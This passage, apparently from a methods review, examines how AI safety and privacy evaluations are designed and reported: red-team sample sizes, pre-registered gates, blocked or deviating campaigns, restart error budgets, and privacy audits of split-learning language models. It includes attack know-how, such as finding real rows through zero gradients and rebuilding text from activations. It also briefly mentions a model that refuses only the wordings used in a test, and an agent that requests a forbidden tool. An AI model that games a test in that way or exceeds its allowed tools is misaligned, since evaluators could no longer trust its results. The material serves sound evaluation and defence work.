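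That disagreement determines how many problems an equivalence test needs. Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give 80% power for a margin of two points if the versions are truly equal. This is too low, because the formula allows for only one of the two tests to fail by chance when either can. The formula in Lakens's guide corrects for this:

n = d × ((1.645 + 1.282) / m)²

Here d is the share of problems on which the versions disagree (0.177) and m is the margin (0.02). The evaluation needs about 3,780 problems, since 2,730 would give only about 60% power. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of problems needed.

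### What red-team evaluations can prove

Kaur applies the zero-failure calculation to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. An evaluation must meet three conditions before its result says anything about deployment:

- Statistical sufficiency: the sample is large enough to detect the differences that matter.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent those the model will meet in use.
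- Structural generalization: the model avoids the harm itself and has not merely learned to refuse the wordings in the test.

A larger sample helps only with the first condition, for which Kaur compares a harm rate of p with a rate half as high. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of ((1 − p/2)/(1 − p))^n. With 520 prompts, the factor is about 14 if p is 1% but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. The table gives the number of such prompts that Kaur requires for each claim.

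| Claim after a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a calculated upper limit | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
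| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

To choose a row, an evaluator needs to know how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last row. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every claim at a harm rate of 1% but only for the upper limit at 0.01%. Kaur concludes that, for very rare catastrophic harms, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and look for other evidence.

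Kaur claims that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This surprising claim is easy to misread because it compares two reassuring results. A model with that rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so finding just one also favours a lower rate. A single reproduced harmful output still proves that the model can produce it, however many other trials are clean.

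Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attack shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% of both, a failed attack provides no evidence. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and an evaluator would have to estimate the success rate on unsafe models with a positive control, such as a model known to have the dangerous ability. The evaluator must also count a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because 100 prompts that are each based on the last reply are not 100 independent trials.

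Kaur wants developers to register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. That deadline is too late if the developer has already seen the results. Kaur's reporting template is stricter in that it requires developers to fix the smallest detectable effect in advance. The template also includes the unit of counting, the exact number of trials and harmful outputs, the positive control's results and the strongest claim in the table that the test supports. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

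### Gates that select inflated estimates

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, objects to a common type of pass/fail rule. Reynolds had planned to study whether models respond correctly to who is giving an instruction. The original plan counted an effect only if the lower end of its 95% interval was above 0.20 in at least three of four sets of test items. Reynolds withdrew the rule before collecting any data because it passes only high estimates, which are too large on average.

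For example, suppose the true effect is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.10. An estimate must be almost 0.40 for the lower end of its interval to exceed 0.20. Only about 7% of studies would pass, and all of them would overstate the effect by more than half.

Reynolds still treats 0.20 as the smallest effect worth acting on and uses it to decide how much data to collect. The revised plan replaces the separate gates with a single multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls the noisier ones towards the average. In a pilot experiment, three language-model judges graded 54 answers, first with the expected answer in view and then without it. For one judge, hiding the expected answer reduced agreement with the author's labels on policy compliance by 16.7 points. Pooling the estimates in this way lowered that figure to 9.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 25.7.

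In safety testing, a gate on the upper limit of a failure rate creates the opposite bias. Some models pass because they happened to fail less often than usual during the test, so the published failure rates of models that passed will be too low on average. The gate can still screen out models that fail too often, since a model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Reynolds's criticism therefore applies more strongly to quoting the failure rates of models that passed than to using a gate to make a decision.

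Pooling has its own risk. If a model is safe in nine categories of harm and dangerous in the tenth, a pooled estimate may make the tenth look milder than it is, especially when that category has few trials. An evaluator can reduce both problems by registering a separate gate for each serious harm, using the pooled model to estimate effect sizes, and publishing the raw counts for every category, including those that failed.

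## Blocked campaigns, deviations and narrower claims

The calculations in the previous section assume that the evaluator collected the data her plan called for. Sometimes she can't, because a provider refuses some of her requests, a server fails halfway through, or the registered analysis software doesn't work. The conclusions she may still draw depend mainly on what she had seen when she departed from the plan and on whether she reports the departure.

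### Amendments, deviations and silent changes

An amendment is a dated change made to the plan before collecting the data it governs. Suppose the evaluator in the email case learns before her first run that the company's server limits replies to 250 words, although her plan says 300. She can write the new limit into the plan, seal it the same way as the original, and continue. The campaign can still end in any of the five outcomes, and she judges it against the amended plan.

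If she discovers the limit only after the runs, it is a deviation, and she has to disclose it and work out what it affected. Here it affected nothing, because a match needs only 50 words, so successes still count. A deviation that spoiled all the scores would invalidate the campaign, and one that spoiled only some of them would narrow the claim. If she changes the analysis because of results she has seen, the new analysis is exploratory.

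A silent change is a change to the registered plan that the researcher doesn't report. Readers who find out about it can no longer treat the result as registered, even if the change was harmless, because they don't know what else she changed. If the change also affected what the scores measure, the campaign is invalid.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters whether a rule is changed before or after scoring. Its Discovery Certification Protocol checks whether an AI research agent's result depended on its experiments. Auditors give fresh agents the same starting information but none of the first agent's measurements, and count how many still reach its score. During one audit, the team decided to count certain timed-out runs as failed attempts. They recorded the decision after the audit had started but before scoring the stage it affected,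 and the verdict was the same under both rules. In another audit, one of the 96 fresh agents created an extra file, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. The file held nothing secret, so the team decided to ignore such files, but they made this decision after scoring that stage. The new rule turned an inconclusive result into a pass, which they report as exploratory.

In a third audit, the software had misapplied a written rule about the order in which agents read and write files. Ning and colleagues corrected the software, rechecked all 120 saved runs and kept the resulting pass as a regular result. This is defensible because the rule did not change. Still, someone outside the team should check any correction that turns a disappointing verdict into a pass.

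Silent changes can also be accidental. An early experiment in *EnvOS* tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 would correct a clinic booking when it saw updated information. It succeeded in six of ten runs with the information and in none of ten without it. Under the plan, a run with the information counted only if the agent opened a screenshot showing it, but the software never enforced this rule. Sonnet opened the screenshot in all six successes. In three of the four failures, it received the information as text without opening the screenshot. Enforcing the rule would have excluded those three runs and changed the result from six of ten to six of seven. After seeing the results, the researchers changed the rule to accept either text or an image and published the figures under both versions.

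The registered rule was bad because the agent chose whether to open the screenshot. Dropping the runs in which it didn't open it would have removed the failures that the experiment was meant to count.

### Which failed runs to replace

The main experiments in *EnvOS* change a record after the agent has read it, such as the location of a clinic appointment, and check whether the agent acts on the outdated version. The registered validity table sorts runs by what went wrong:

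| What happened | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| The provider rejects the request before the agent acts | Replace the run |
| An action crashes or the application becomes unreadable | Replace the run |
| The scoring software fails | Repair and retest the software, then replace the run |
| The agent gets the wrong experimental condition | Replace the run |
| The record changes at the wrong moment | Replace the run |
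| The log reports a change but the record shows none | Replace the run |
| A notice appears on screen but never reaches the agent | Replace the run |
| The agent uses up its 48 actions without succeeding | Count it as a failure |
| The agent never opens a notice that it could have opened | Count the run |
| The agent fails a control task through its own behaviour | Count it as a failure |
| The agent succeeds | Count it as a success |

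The researchers replace a run if the test broke down, and count it if the agent had a fair chance to finish the task. An agent that runs out of actions had that chance, so the run counts. Suppose an agent finishes the task in 60% of runs and uses up its actions without finishing in the other 40%. If the researchers replaced every unfinished run, they would report a success rate of 100% instead of 60%.

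In a safety test where the agent plays the attacker, the same rule favours the developer, because an attack that runs out of actions counts as a failure. The plan should therefore allow at least as many actions as a real attacker could take.

The plan also limited replacements to two per cell (one task under one condition) and six per block (one model's full set of runs). Without a limit, a researcher could keep blaming technical faults until the results improved. She must also decide whether a run is valid before checking whether it succeeded. Earlier experiments in the project checked for success first, so successful runs never had to pass the validity check. The researchers re-examined 53 of these successes and found nine that at least one version of their delivery rule would have excluded.

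In the main clinic experiment, Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 bookings under each of three conditions. It succeeded in none when the screen showed nothing extra, in two when a reminder linked to the original record, and in 15 when the screen showed the new location. Including three control runs, the block needed 51 valid runs and took 53 attempts.

The matching block for Sonnet 5 had only 21 of its 51 runs by the registered cutoff. The researchers drew no conclusion from it, so it counts as blocked. They also planned a screenshot-only version of another task but stopped it before any model took part. Their checks had found that 18 of 144 pages did not fit on the screen and 4 of 404 values were unreadable. That campaign also counts as blocked, though it used very few resources.

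### A leakage study without its registered test

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, studied whether a language model that answers questions by looking up documents reveals more personal data when a question contains a stereotype about the person. They created 800 documents in English about people with English, Latin American, Arabic or Hindi names, each containing one invented item such as a phone number. They asked the model for 100 of these items per culture in five ways. They mainly compared questions containing a stereotype, such as "who comes from a religious immigrant family", with questions containing a neutral cultural description.

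The registered estimand was based on leaks that got past a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, when the prompt asked for a summary. Li and colleagues never measured it. Instead, they asked for each item directly and counted leaks before any filtering. They explain in their log that with summary prompts the model leaked 96–100% of the time before filtering, which left almost no room for a difference. This is a weak reason to abandon the registered comparison, because leak rates after filtering might have left plenty of room for one. About the missing filter, they write little more than that they did not run it and used a simpler pattern-matching filter.

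In three cultures, the stereotype made no significant difference. With Latin American names, the model leaked less often after a stereotype (70%) than after a neutral description (80%), the opposite of the prediction. But in 17 of 20 responses counted as name leaks in the stereotype group, the model had repeated the name in the question. When the name questions were excluded, no difference was significant after correction for testing four cultures. The team also tried seven new neutral descriptions for the Latin American names. The neutral rate fell from 80% to 70% and the difference disappeared, so the three original descriptions had probably produced unusually many leaks.

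Li and colleagues state that they have no confirmatory result and limit their conclusion to the measure they used. They call their finding "no detection" because their sample could reliably detect only differences of about 11 to 13 percentage points or more.

"Blocked" fits the registered claim best. "Narrowed" doesn't fit, because leaks before a filter are a different quantity from leaks after it. The filter might catch all the extra leaks that stereotypes cause, or it might miss only those. The replacement study is a legitimate exploration, except for the name scores, which are invalid as a measure of leaked documents because the model could repeat a name without looking anything up.

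### A registered script that could not run

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had complete data but no working analysis for *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They studied what happens when an AI agent takes over a task and the record of earlier steps is wrong. They froze a task just after an agent had changed a database, then varied whether the record reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. The 65 groups of tasks, four combinations, two models and two repeats produced 1,040 runs.

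A record of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the change was missing from the database, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was present. The registered estimand, the difference between these two effects, was 27 points (97.5% confidence interval 14 to 42).

The registered script would run only after a replay check on the final databases, and the check needed a file that the collection software could not write. The team had collected the data with a separate program, whose runs the original software did not recognise. They wrote a new script without the check rather than make the file by hand, and kept the same estimand, resampling method and random seed. A second version, written without code from the first, agreed on all 16 comparisons and all 12 averages. Re-running the agents' recorded code from the saved starting points reproduced all 1,040 verdicts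 and 1,037 of the final databases. The other three differed only in a randomly generated delivery time.

Strictly, the registered analysis is blocked, because its precondition never held. It isn't "invalid", because nothing suggests the scores are wrong, or "narrowed", because the researchers dropped no part of the claim. The 27-point result is a re-analysis, like the one Panossian ran after a failed gate. It deserves nearly as much trust as a registered result, because the team kept the registered estimand and the re-run replaced the missing check. They could have found the problem by running a few pilots through the whole process, including the final script.

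Another experiment in the same study, which tested how a false claim of success redirects the next agent's effort, was blocked for a more ordinary reason. It ended with 4,068 of 4,320 planned runs. A provider had refused 45 of the missing runs and the plan did not allow retries, so the experiment can never be completed. The registered script did not accept partial data, and the team decided which runs to analyse only after collection had stopped. The estimated effect was 4.6 points, but the lower end of its interval was 2.989 and the plan required it to exceed 3. Pakhomov and colleagues reported the result as unresolved instead of rounding up. Two versions of this analysis agreed on all 50 comparisons, but this only helps to rule out coding errors, since both relied on choices made after data collection.

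### One missing run out of 1,200

*The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested whether AI agents repair software more often if they plan first. The study plan required a valid result from all 1,200 runs in the campaign, 720 with a limit of 12,000 tokens and 480 with a limit of 24,000. In one of the 12,000-token runs, the agent asked for a search tool that was not allowed during planning. Retries did not resolve the problem, which left the campaign one result short.

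After the runs had stopped but before comparing the groups, Zhang and colleagues wrote a deviation plan. They would calculate everything twice, counting the missing run once as a failure and once as a success, and accept only conclusions that held both ways. Planning worked better when the planner could read the description of the fault, by 16.25 points in one calculation and 16.67 in the other (p < 0.003 in both). The figures are close because one run is only 1/240 of its group. The team still classed the whole campaign as incomplete and treated even the 480 complete runs only as supporting evidence.

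"Blocked" is the right label under their plan, because the campaign did not finish and failed its gate. Unlike most blocked campaigns, though, this one provides good evidence about the claim, and the gate was too strict. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unresolvable error, all 1,200 runs will produce a result only 30% of the time. A rule like the one in *EnvOS* might also have avoided the problem. The agent chose to ask for a forbidden tool, so a plan could reasonably count the run as the agent's failure, which would have made the campaign complete.

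Filling in missing results both ways works only when few are missing. In the Sonnet block, 30 of 51 runs are missing, so almost any conclusion would be possible. In the email test, even one missing run out of 15 is too many, because that run might have been the one that broke the limit.

### Restarts and the error budget

After a blocked campaign, an evaluator will usually want to try again. Each new start also gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. As the previous section showed, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Suppose its developer stops each campaign at the first failure, blames a technical fault and starts again. The chance of at least one clean campaign in k starts is

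1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This is 23% for five starts and 40% for ten. A reader who sees only the clean campaign will assume it is 5%.

The Discovery Certification Protocol fixes an error budget in advance. Ning and colleagues count every confirmatory audit they start against that budget, including audits that never finish. If equipment fails before an agent has done anything, they follow a preset replacement rule, but the start stays on the record.

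In the example, the developer could set a total budget of 5% and allow up to five starts at 1% each. A model that fails 1% of the time must then have at most a 1% chance of passing any one campaign, so 0.99^n must be no more than 0.01. That requires 459 clean trials instead of 299. Even if the developer uses all five starts, the chance that such a model passes one of them stays below 5%. A developer who expects to need only one start can give it a larger share:

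| Starts allowed | Share of the error budget | Clean trials required |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 299 |
| Five, equal shares | 1% each | 459 in each |
| Five, larger first share | 3%, then 0.5% each | 349 in the first, 528 in each later one |

The budget also has to cover all the tests within an audit. In two of their audits, Ning and colleagues gave 1% to the test of whether fresh agents could match the original score and divided the other 4% among six further checks. With that 1%, they needed 90 fresh attempts without a match to show that an agent would succeed less than 5% of the time, and they ran 96.

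A campaign that ends in a power cut still counts as an attempt. This may seem harsh, but otherwise someone would have to decide which failed starts to excuse, and that person would often know how the campaign was going.

An error budget works only if someone records every start. The protocol calls for an independent authority to do this, but Ning and colleagues kept the records of their own audits, and none of those audits has a formal certificate. Anyone using an error budget also still has to report what an abandoned campaign found. If a developer stops four campaigns at the first failure in each and then runs a clean fifth, the four failures still count.

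### How to state a narrower claim

When the evaluator can support only part of the registered claim, she must say what she dropped and must not present the smaller claim as the one she registered. In the case where her script could not match German emails, she could write, "The model met the criterion for 800 English emails. The plan also covered 200 German emails, which the test could not assess." The first sentence is true, but if it appeared alone, the company's customers would think it applied to the whole plan. Both sentences belong in the summary because many readers will see nothing else.

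Li and colleagues put "exploratory" and "no-detection" in their title, and their abstract mentions the missing registered test before any results. However, they kept the registered name, "Stereotype-Trigger Leakage Delta", for the quantity they measured instead. By their own count, only seven of the 15 phrases they used with Latin American names are stereotypes. The others describe things like family customs and religious practice. They explain all this, but someone who finds the name next to a number in another paper will probably assume that it refers to the registered measure, a mistake that a new name would have prevented.

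## Applying the method to privacy claims

A privacy claim usually covers every attack of a certain kind, so a single working attack refutes it. Suppose the evaluator collects 15,000 replies in the email campaign and none contains a real email. A month later, a student gives the model the same opening words, asks it to continue in capital letters, and receives 40 real emails. The company's claim is false. The evaluator's result is still valid, but it applies only to the three prompts she used.

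An evaluator can report a breach after a single successful attack that passed its controls. Reporting a non-detection for the whole claim requires a working attack on every channel the claim mentions, and even then someone may find a better attack later.

### Lower bounds from differential privacy audits

Differential privacy offers something stronger than a failed attack, which is a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

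P(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ E) + δ

When ε and δ are small, the procedure would have produced much the same model without any one person's record, so an observer can learn little from the model about whether that record was in the training data.

The proof applies to the procedure on paper, but programmers can make mistakes when they implement it. Auditors look for these mistakes by attacking the finished model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The auditor randomly chooses which of her test records go into the training data. She then uses a membership inference attack to guess from the model's behaviour whether each record was in that data, and counts her correct guesses.

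If δ is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73.1% for an ε of 1. Suppose a developer claims an ε of 1 and the auditor guesses 800 of 1,000 records correctly. That is far too many to be luck, so the claim is false, and ε is at least about 1.25 with 95% confidence. If she guesses only 500 correctly, her lower bound is zero. The true ε might be zero, but it might also be 10 if her attack is poor. An audit can refute a claimed ε but cannot confirm it, although a lower bound close to the proven limit shows that the limit is about right.

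### When a membership score is invalid

An outside auditor usually cannot control the training. She can only collect records she knows were in the training data (members) and records she knows were not (non-members), and the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. In an example from Cebere and colleagues, the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. Vocabulary and topic are enough to tell many of them apart, so a membership attack would score well even against a model whose outputs did not depend on its training data.

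Such a score fails the general test for invalidity because it measures the age of the books. Unlike most of the faults described so far, which hid a leak, this one makes a leak appear where there is none. The same problem affects the email case. Emails written after training ended are a good negative control for verbatim recitation, but they are poor non-members for a membership test because they mention newer dates and products. For that test, the evaluator should ask the company to set aside a random sample of emails before it trains the model.

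When it is too late for that, Cebere and colleagues propose a correction. The auditor first estimates each record's propensity score π, the probability that it is a member judging by its content alone. She then discards some of the attack's guesses at random, discarding more where the content strongly indicates whether the record is a member. In one version of the method, she keeps every guess at π = 0.5, one in four at π = 0.8, and about 1% at π = 0.99. If the content reveals membership completely, no valid audit is possible.

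Cebere and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data where they knew the true leakage. As they made the records' content more revealing, the uncorrected audit's lower bound rose above the true value, although the mechanism they were auditing had not changed. The corrected bounds stayed valid. The method's weak point is the propensity score, which the auditor has to estimate. If her estimates are too close to 0.5, she will still mistake a difference in content for a leak. Nobody can prove the estimates right, so Cebere and colleagues suggest publishing them and letting sceptics try to build a better predictor.

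A membership attack can also mislead because members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 13 attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Researchers normally test such attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, whereas a real attacker will mostly meet non-members. If a share p of the candidates are members, the attack's precision, meaning the share of its "member" verdicts that are right, is

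precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

TPR is the share of members that the attack identifies, and FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. An early attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, had a precision of 97% when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. At the same TPR and FPR, precision falls to 78% if only one candidate in ten is a member.

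Jebreel and colleagues called an attack reliable if its precision was at least 95% when 10% of the candidates were members. Only 16 of the 61 combinations qualified. For some of the other 45, the original papers did not include the figures needed to decide. Meeting the criterion also doesn't rule out a difference in content between members and non-members, so a "reliable" attack could still have an invalid score.

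No attack met all of the review's conditions, which also required the attack to use a practical amount of computation and the target model to be accurate and not overfitted to its training data. The review concludes that membership inference is a weak threat and that defending against it with differential privacy is often not worth the loss of accuracy. This is a reasonable description of the published attacks, but the review relies on their failure to argue that better attacks will not matter. The average also hides the records most at risk. An attack called LiRA identified only 2.2% of the members of CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, but misidentified just one non-member in 100,000 as a member. The review considers LiRA impractical because it needs 32 to 256 extra models, but a developer auditing its own small model might well be able to train that many.

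### The channel nobody had declared

The most detailed example of pre-registered gates in privacy testing is a series of four 2026 papers by two researchers at Setloop.io. The papers belong to a single research programme, partly about the researchers' own system, so they do not independently confirm one another.

All four concern split learning, in which a client with private text runs some layers of a language model and rents a server to run the rest. The client keeps the text and sends the server its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. During training, the two sides also exchange gradients, which describe how changes to those numbers would affect the model's error.

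*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examined a system in which the client hid its activations among decoys. Each message, or frame, had 80 rows, of which 32 came from the training text and 48 were decoys. The client also compressed and scrambled the rows and added noise to them. The system had passed an earlier evaluation that attacked the activations.

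But the client also sent gradients to the server, which the evaluation had not listed among the things an attacker could see. The client calculated the model's error from the real rows only, so every decoy's gradient was exactly zero. The server could find the real rows by their non-zero gradients.

For the new evaluation, Politis and Pappas first listed nine kinds of attack that the server could attempt. Their main measure was the share of tokens an attack identified correctly, minus the 5% to 6% baseline from always guessing the most common token. The system failed if the upper confidence limit on the score of the best of nine attack variants was more than 1.0 percentage point above this baseline.

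The researchers planted leaks of known strength to test what the gate could detect. When the leak covered 4% of the data, the measured effect was 0.35 points and the gate did not detect it. The gate did detect a 6% leak, and at 10% the effect was 4.19 points. A pass is therefore weak evidence against leaks much smaller than 6%. A separate measure of membership hardly changed when leaks were planted, so the researchers stopped using it in decisions.

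As a negative control, the researchers retrained each gradient attack on shuffled labels, which should leave it no better than the baseline. In all nine main runs, the shuffled version stayed within 0.08 points of the baseline. Shuffling also showed that an apparent privacy breach was false. One attack had seemed to identify which rows were in the training data, with a steady advantage over chance in six runs, but it kept that advantage when the labels were shuffled. The supposed members were rows the researchers had used to train the attack itself, and they withdrew the finding.

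The zeros identified every real row in all 4,096 frames of each of the nine runs. Only the last three runs followed the fixed protocol, and the first six were exploratory. This difference hardly matters for the zeros, which follow from how the client calculates the error, but it matters more for the attack on the text. That attack beat the baseline by 0.65 to 1.50 points. The average was 0.92 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.09), so the data do not show whether the typical effect is above or below one point. The attack mostly recognised common tokens and did not reconstruct any sentences.

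The system's protections raised the model's prediction error by about 0.92 nats (a unit of information), while the plan allowed 0.35, so one could object that nobody would deploy it. Politis and Pappas therefore tested a version that gave the server fewer layers and met the quality limit. In all six runs, this version also passed the gate for activations alone but failed when the attack combined activations and gradients, with an upper limit 1.44 to 2.18 points above the baseline. The paper describes these as runs on two datasets, but both are taken from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

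The fix limited the size of each row's gradient and added random noise, so decoys no longer had zeros. In three runs, the check for zeros failed on all 1,024 frames, and the combined attack passed the gate at about 0.48 points. The model's error rose by only about 0.01 nats. However, any noise defeats a search for exact zeros. An attacker could instead compare the sizes of the noisy gradients, since the real rows still contain a signal that the decoys lack. The attacks scored after the fix did not include that comparison.

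Politis and Pappas do not call the repaired system safe. They list five kinds of attack they did not measure, including attacks that use timing or combine observations from many training steps. They also disclose a deviation from the protocol, which required keeping whole documents out of training for the quality test. The software instead divided the text into consecutive blocks, so a document could be partly in the training data and partly in the test. This may make the quality figures look slightly better than they should.

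### A pass mark of two points

The decoy system had its defences switched on, so it could not show how much gradients reveal in general. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured this on an undefended GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers. The client ran the first six layers, and the server ran the rest and returned the gradients.

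Two attackers tried to rebuild 256 passages of 32 tokens each. Both had the public GPT-2 weights and 32 public passages for practice, but only one could see the gradients. For each position in a passage, an attacker listed 32 candidate tokens, ran them through its copy of the client's layers, and kept those whose activations best matched what the client had sent. The attacker with gradients used them to choose up to half of its candidates.

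The plan fixed the main comparison, which was between the share of tokens an attacker recovered with gradients and the share recovered without them. To pass, the lower end of the 95% interval for the gain had to be above two percentage points. Across ten trained models, the attacker recovered 94.20% of the tokens without gradients and 97.38% with them. The gain was 3.17 points, with an interval from 2.72 to 3.64, so the test passed. When the researchers swapped in gradients from the wrong passage, recovery was 93.91%, slightly worse than with no gradients. The gain therefore came from information in the gradients and not from the change in how the attacker chose candidates.

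The same attacks look very different if an evaluator counts whole passages. The attacker rebuilt 13.71% of the passages perfectly without gradients and 37.77% with them. The plan set no pass mark for this measure, so the increase is descriptive and doesn't confirm a prediction. The attacker without gradients got the first token wrong in 2,408 of 5,120 attempts, and in 820 of those the only error was a leading space. The email plan ignores spacing, and a similar rule here could have raised the number of perfect passages.

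The choice of measure can also decide whether a defence passes. Against secret mixup, a defence that blends each activation with a decoy, no attack rebuilt more than 1.48% of the passages perfectly, but the attacks still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens. A developer who chose the measure after seeing both figures could easily present the defence as a success.

In a second experiment, Politis and Pappas tested whether it matters which layers the client hands over to the server. To pass, the starting layer had to explain at least 10% of the remaining variation in the results, with a p-value below 0.0125 to correct for four tests per model. Seven of eight tests passed. In the eighth, the starting layer explained 21% of the variation in leakage, but the p-value was 0.019. They reported this test as a failure, although it would have passed without the correction.

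According to an appendix, the project retired the programme's older results on September 10, 2026, because the exact code that produced them was missing. A search of five machines found 5,167 old files, but 772 entries in the file lists pointed to files that nobody could recover. The original pre-registration file for the first stage was never found either.

One of the retired results looks convincing, but Politis and Pappas do not count it. Training had reduced the model's error by an average of 0.0167 nats, compared with a required 0.010 (p = 0.0003), although the comparison could not show how much of that gain came from training on the server. They corrected the arithmetic and published the figures. They also had identifiers and hashes for the code, but a hash can only verify a file, not recreate a lost one. An evaluator should therefore store the sealed plan and the code in at least one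 place that will outlast the project.

### A gate that small samples cannot pass

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, built a similar gate into general software for testing split models. For each attack, the software calculates

excess = 100 × (U − p₀)

Here p₀ is the share of tokens that an attacker would get right by always guessing the most common one, and U is the upper confidence limit on the share that the attack recovered. To pass, a defence needs a largest excess among the attacks of at most one percentage point, at least three runs with different random seeds, and a positive control, in which an attack of the same family has an excess above one point when there is no defence. If the control is missing or too weak, the software reports INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE instead of a pass. It still reports high recovery when there is no control, which is right because only the pass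 depends on the attack being able to work.

The upper limit makes the gate demanding. Suppose the baseline is 5% and an attack does no better than guessing, so it also recovers 5%. To pass, the defence needs an upper limit of at most 6%. The software uses a Wilson interval with a multiplier of z = 2.5392, so the number of scored tokens must be at least

n = z² × U × (1 − U) / (U − p₀)² = 6.447 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.01² ≈ 3,640

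With a baseline of 20%, about what Politis and Pappas found for computer code, the defence would need about 10,700 tokens. Some of their tests scored only 768 tokens. With that many tokens and a 5% baseline, a useless attack has an excess of about 2.4 points, so even a perfect defence would fail. That result would be imprecise and would not be evidence of a leak. The formula treats tokens as independent, but tokens from the same passage are related, so 3,600 tokens is probably too few.

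This strictness protects users when the evaluator is testing a defence. But the software applies the same upper limit to the positive control, where it makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the evaluator runs the control on 768 tokens and the attack does no better than guessing. The upper limit on its excess is 2.4 points, which is above one, so the control qualifies. She then scores 10,000 tokens with the defence switched on. The upper limit falls to about 0.6 points, and the defence passes even though the attack never worked. Politis and Pappas acknowledge that a qualifying control does not prove that an attack is competent, and they tell readers to look at its actual recovery. Requiring the control's lower confidence limit to be above one point would be safer.

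A privacy evaluation needs a quality gate as well as a privacy gate. One tested defence used a fixed random formula to reduce each activation to 64 numbers, and it passed the privacy gate after 100 training steps with an excess of 0.20 points. A longer test showed that the defence had largely prevented the model from learning. Training error stayed between 7.42 and 7.75 nats, compared with about 4.4 without the defence. The attack also did not take account of the formula.

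### Four old campaigns, sorted again

In November 2026, Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, went back over four of their own campaigns and two related security claims. The work is retrospective. They chose the cases and wrote the categories when they already knew the results, so it cannot show how often other people's evaluations go wrong. They sorted each claim into one of five states, which correspond roughly to the outcomes used here:

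| State | When it applies | Example | Outcome for the claim that the defence works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | An attack with valid controls exceeded the threshold | The combined attack on the decoy system | Negative |
| Non-detection | An attack with valid controls stayed under it | The attack on the decoy system's activations alone | Success, for that attack and observer |
| Undetermined | Missing tests or failed controls prevent a pass | A defence with no breach but several untested channels | Blocked |
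| Invalid | A fault means the score does not measure the claim | Labels shifted by one token | Invalid |
| Out of scope | Someone applied the result to an untested situation | Using the activation test to clear the gradients as well | Narrowed to what the test covered |

The shifted labels came from a campaign that was meant to test whether an attacker could recover the client's text from its activations. The software had paired each activation with the token after the one it represented. The campaign therefore measured how well the activations predicted the next token, which is what a language model is trained to do, and did not test whether the attacker could recover the current one. Politis and Pappas keep the figures as a measure of next-token prediction but reject them as evidence of privacy.

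Another campaign compared 19 versions of a split system, with four random seeds for each. The plan required 24 attack probes to cover three kinds of target, four channels and two families of defence. Only four probes passed their controls, and all four tried to recover the input from gradients. All 19 versions had been rejected, and someone could easily have blamed the rejections on the 20 probes that failed their controls.

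The reanalysis shows why that would be wrong. Missing probes prevent a pass, but they do not cancel a breach that a working probe has found. The four working probes had found breaches in 13 of the versions. The other six had an undetermined privacy result, but each had failed a separate requirement, either because the model's quality fell too far or because the server's work brought too little benefit. Repairing the other 20 probes could only have revealed more breaches.

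These 13 breaches are valid under the campaign's rules, but they are still exploratory. Each rests on four seeds, and the researchers did not correct for comparing so many versions. They proposed a confirmation study with eight seeds per version, calculated that it would have at most a 26% chance of confirming the whole set of results, and never ran it.

A later pilot used rebuilt probes to test seven defences with three seeds each. One probe predicted which of five types the next character belonged to, and another estimated how much punctuation the text contained. Neither probe recovers the text itself, but the plan allowed an advantage of at most 0.02 on either. The next-character probe scored between 0.097 and 0.112 against all seven defences, and its controls passed every time. The punctuation probe scored between 0.79 and 0.89 where its controls passed.

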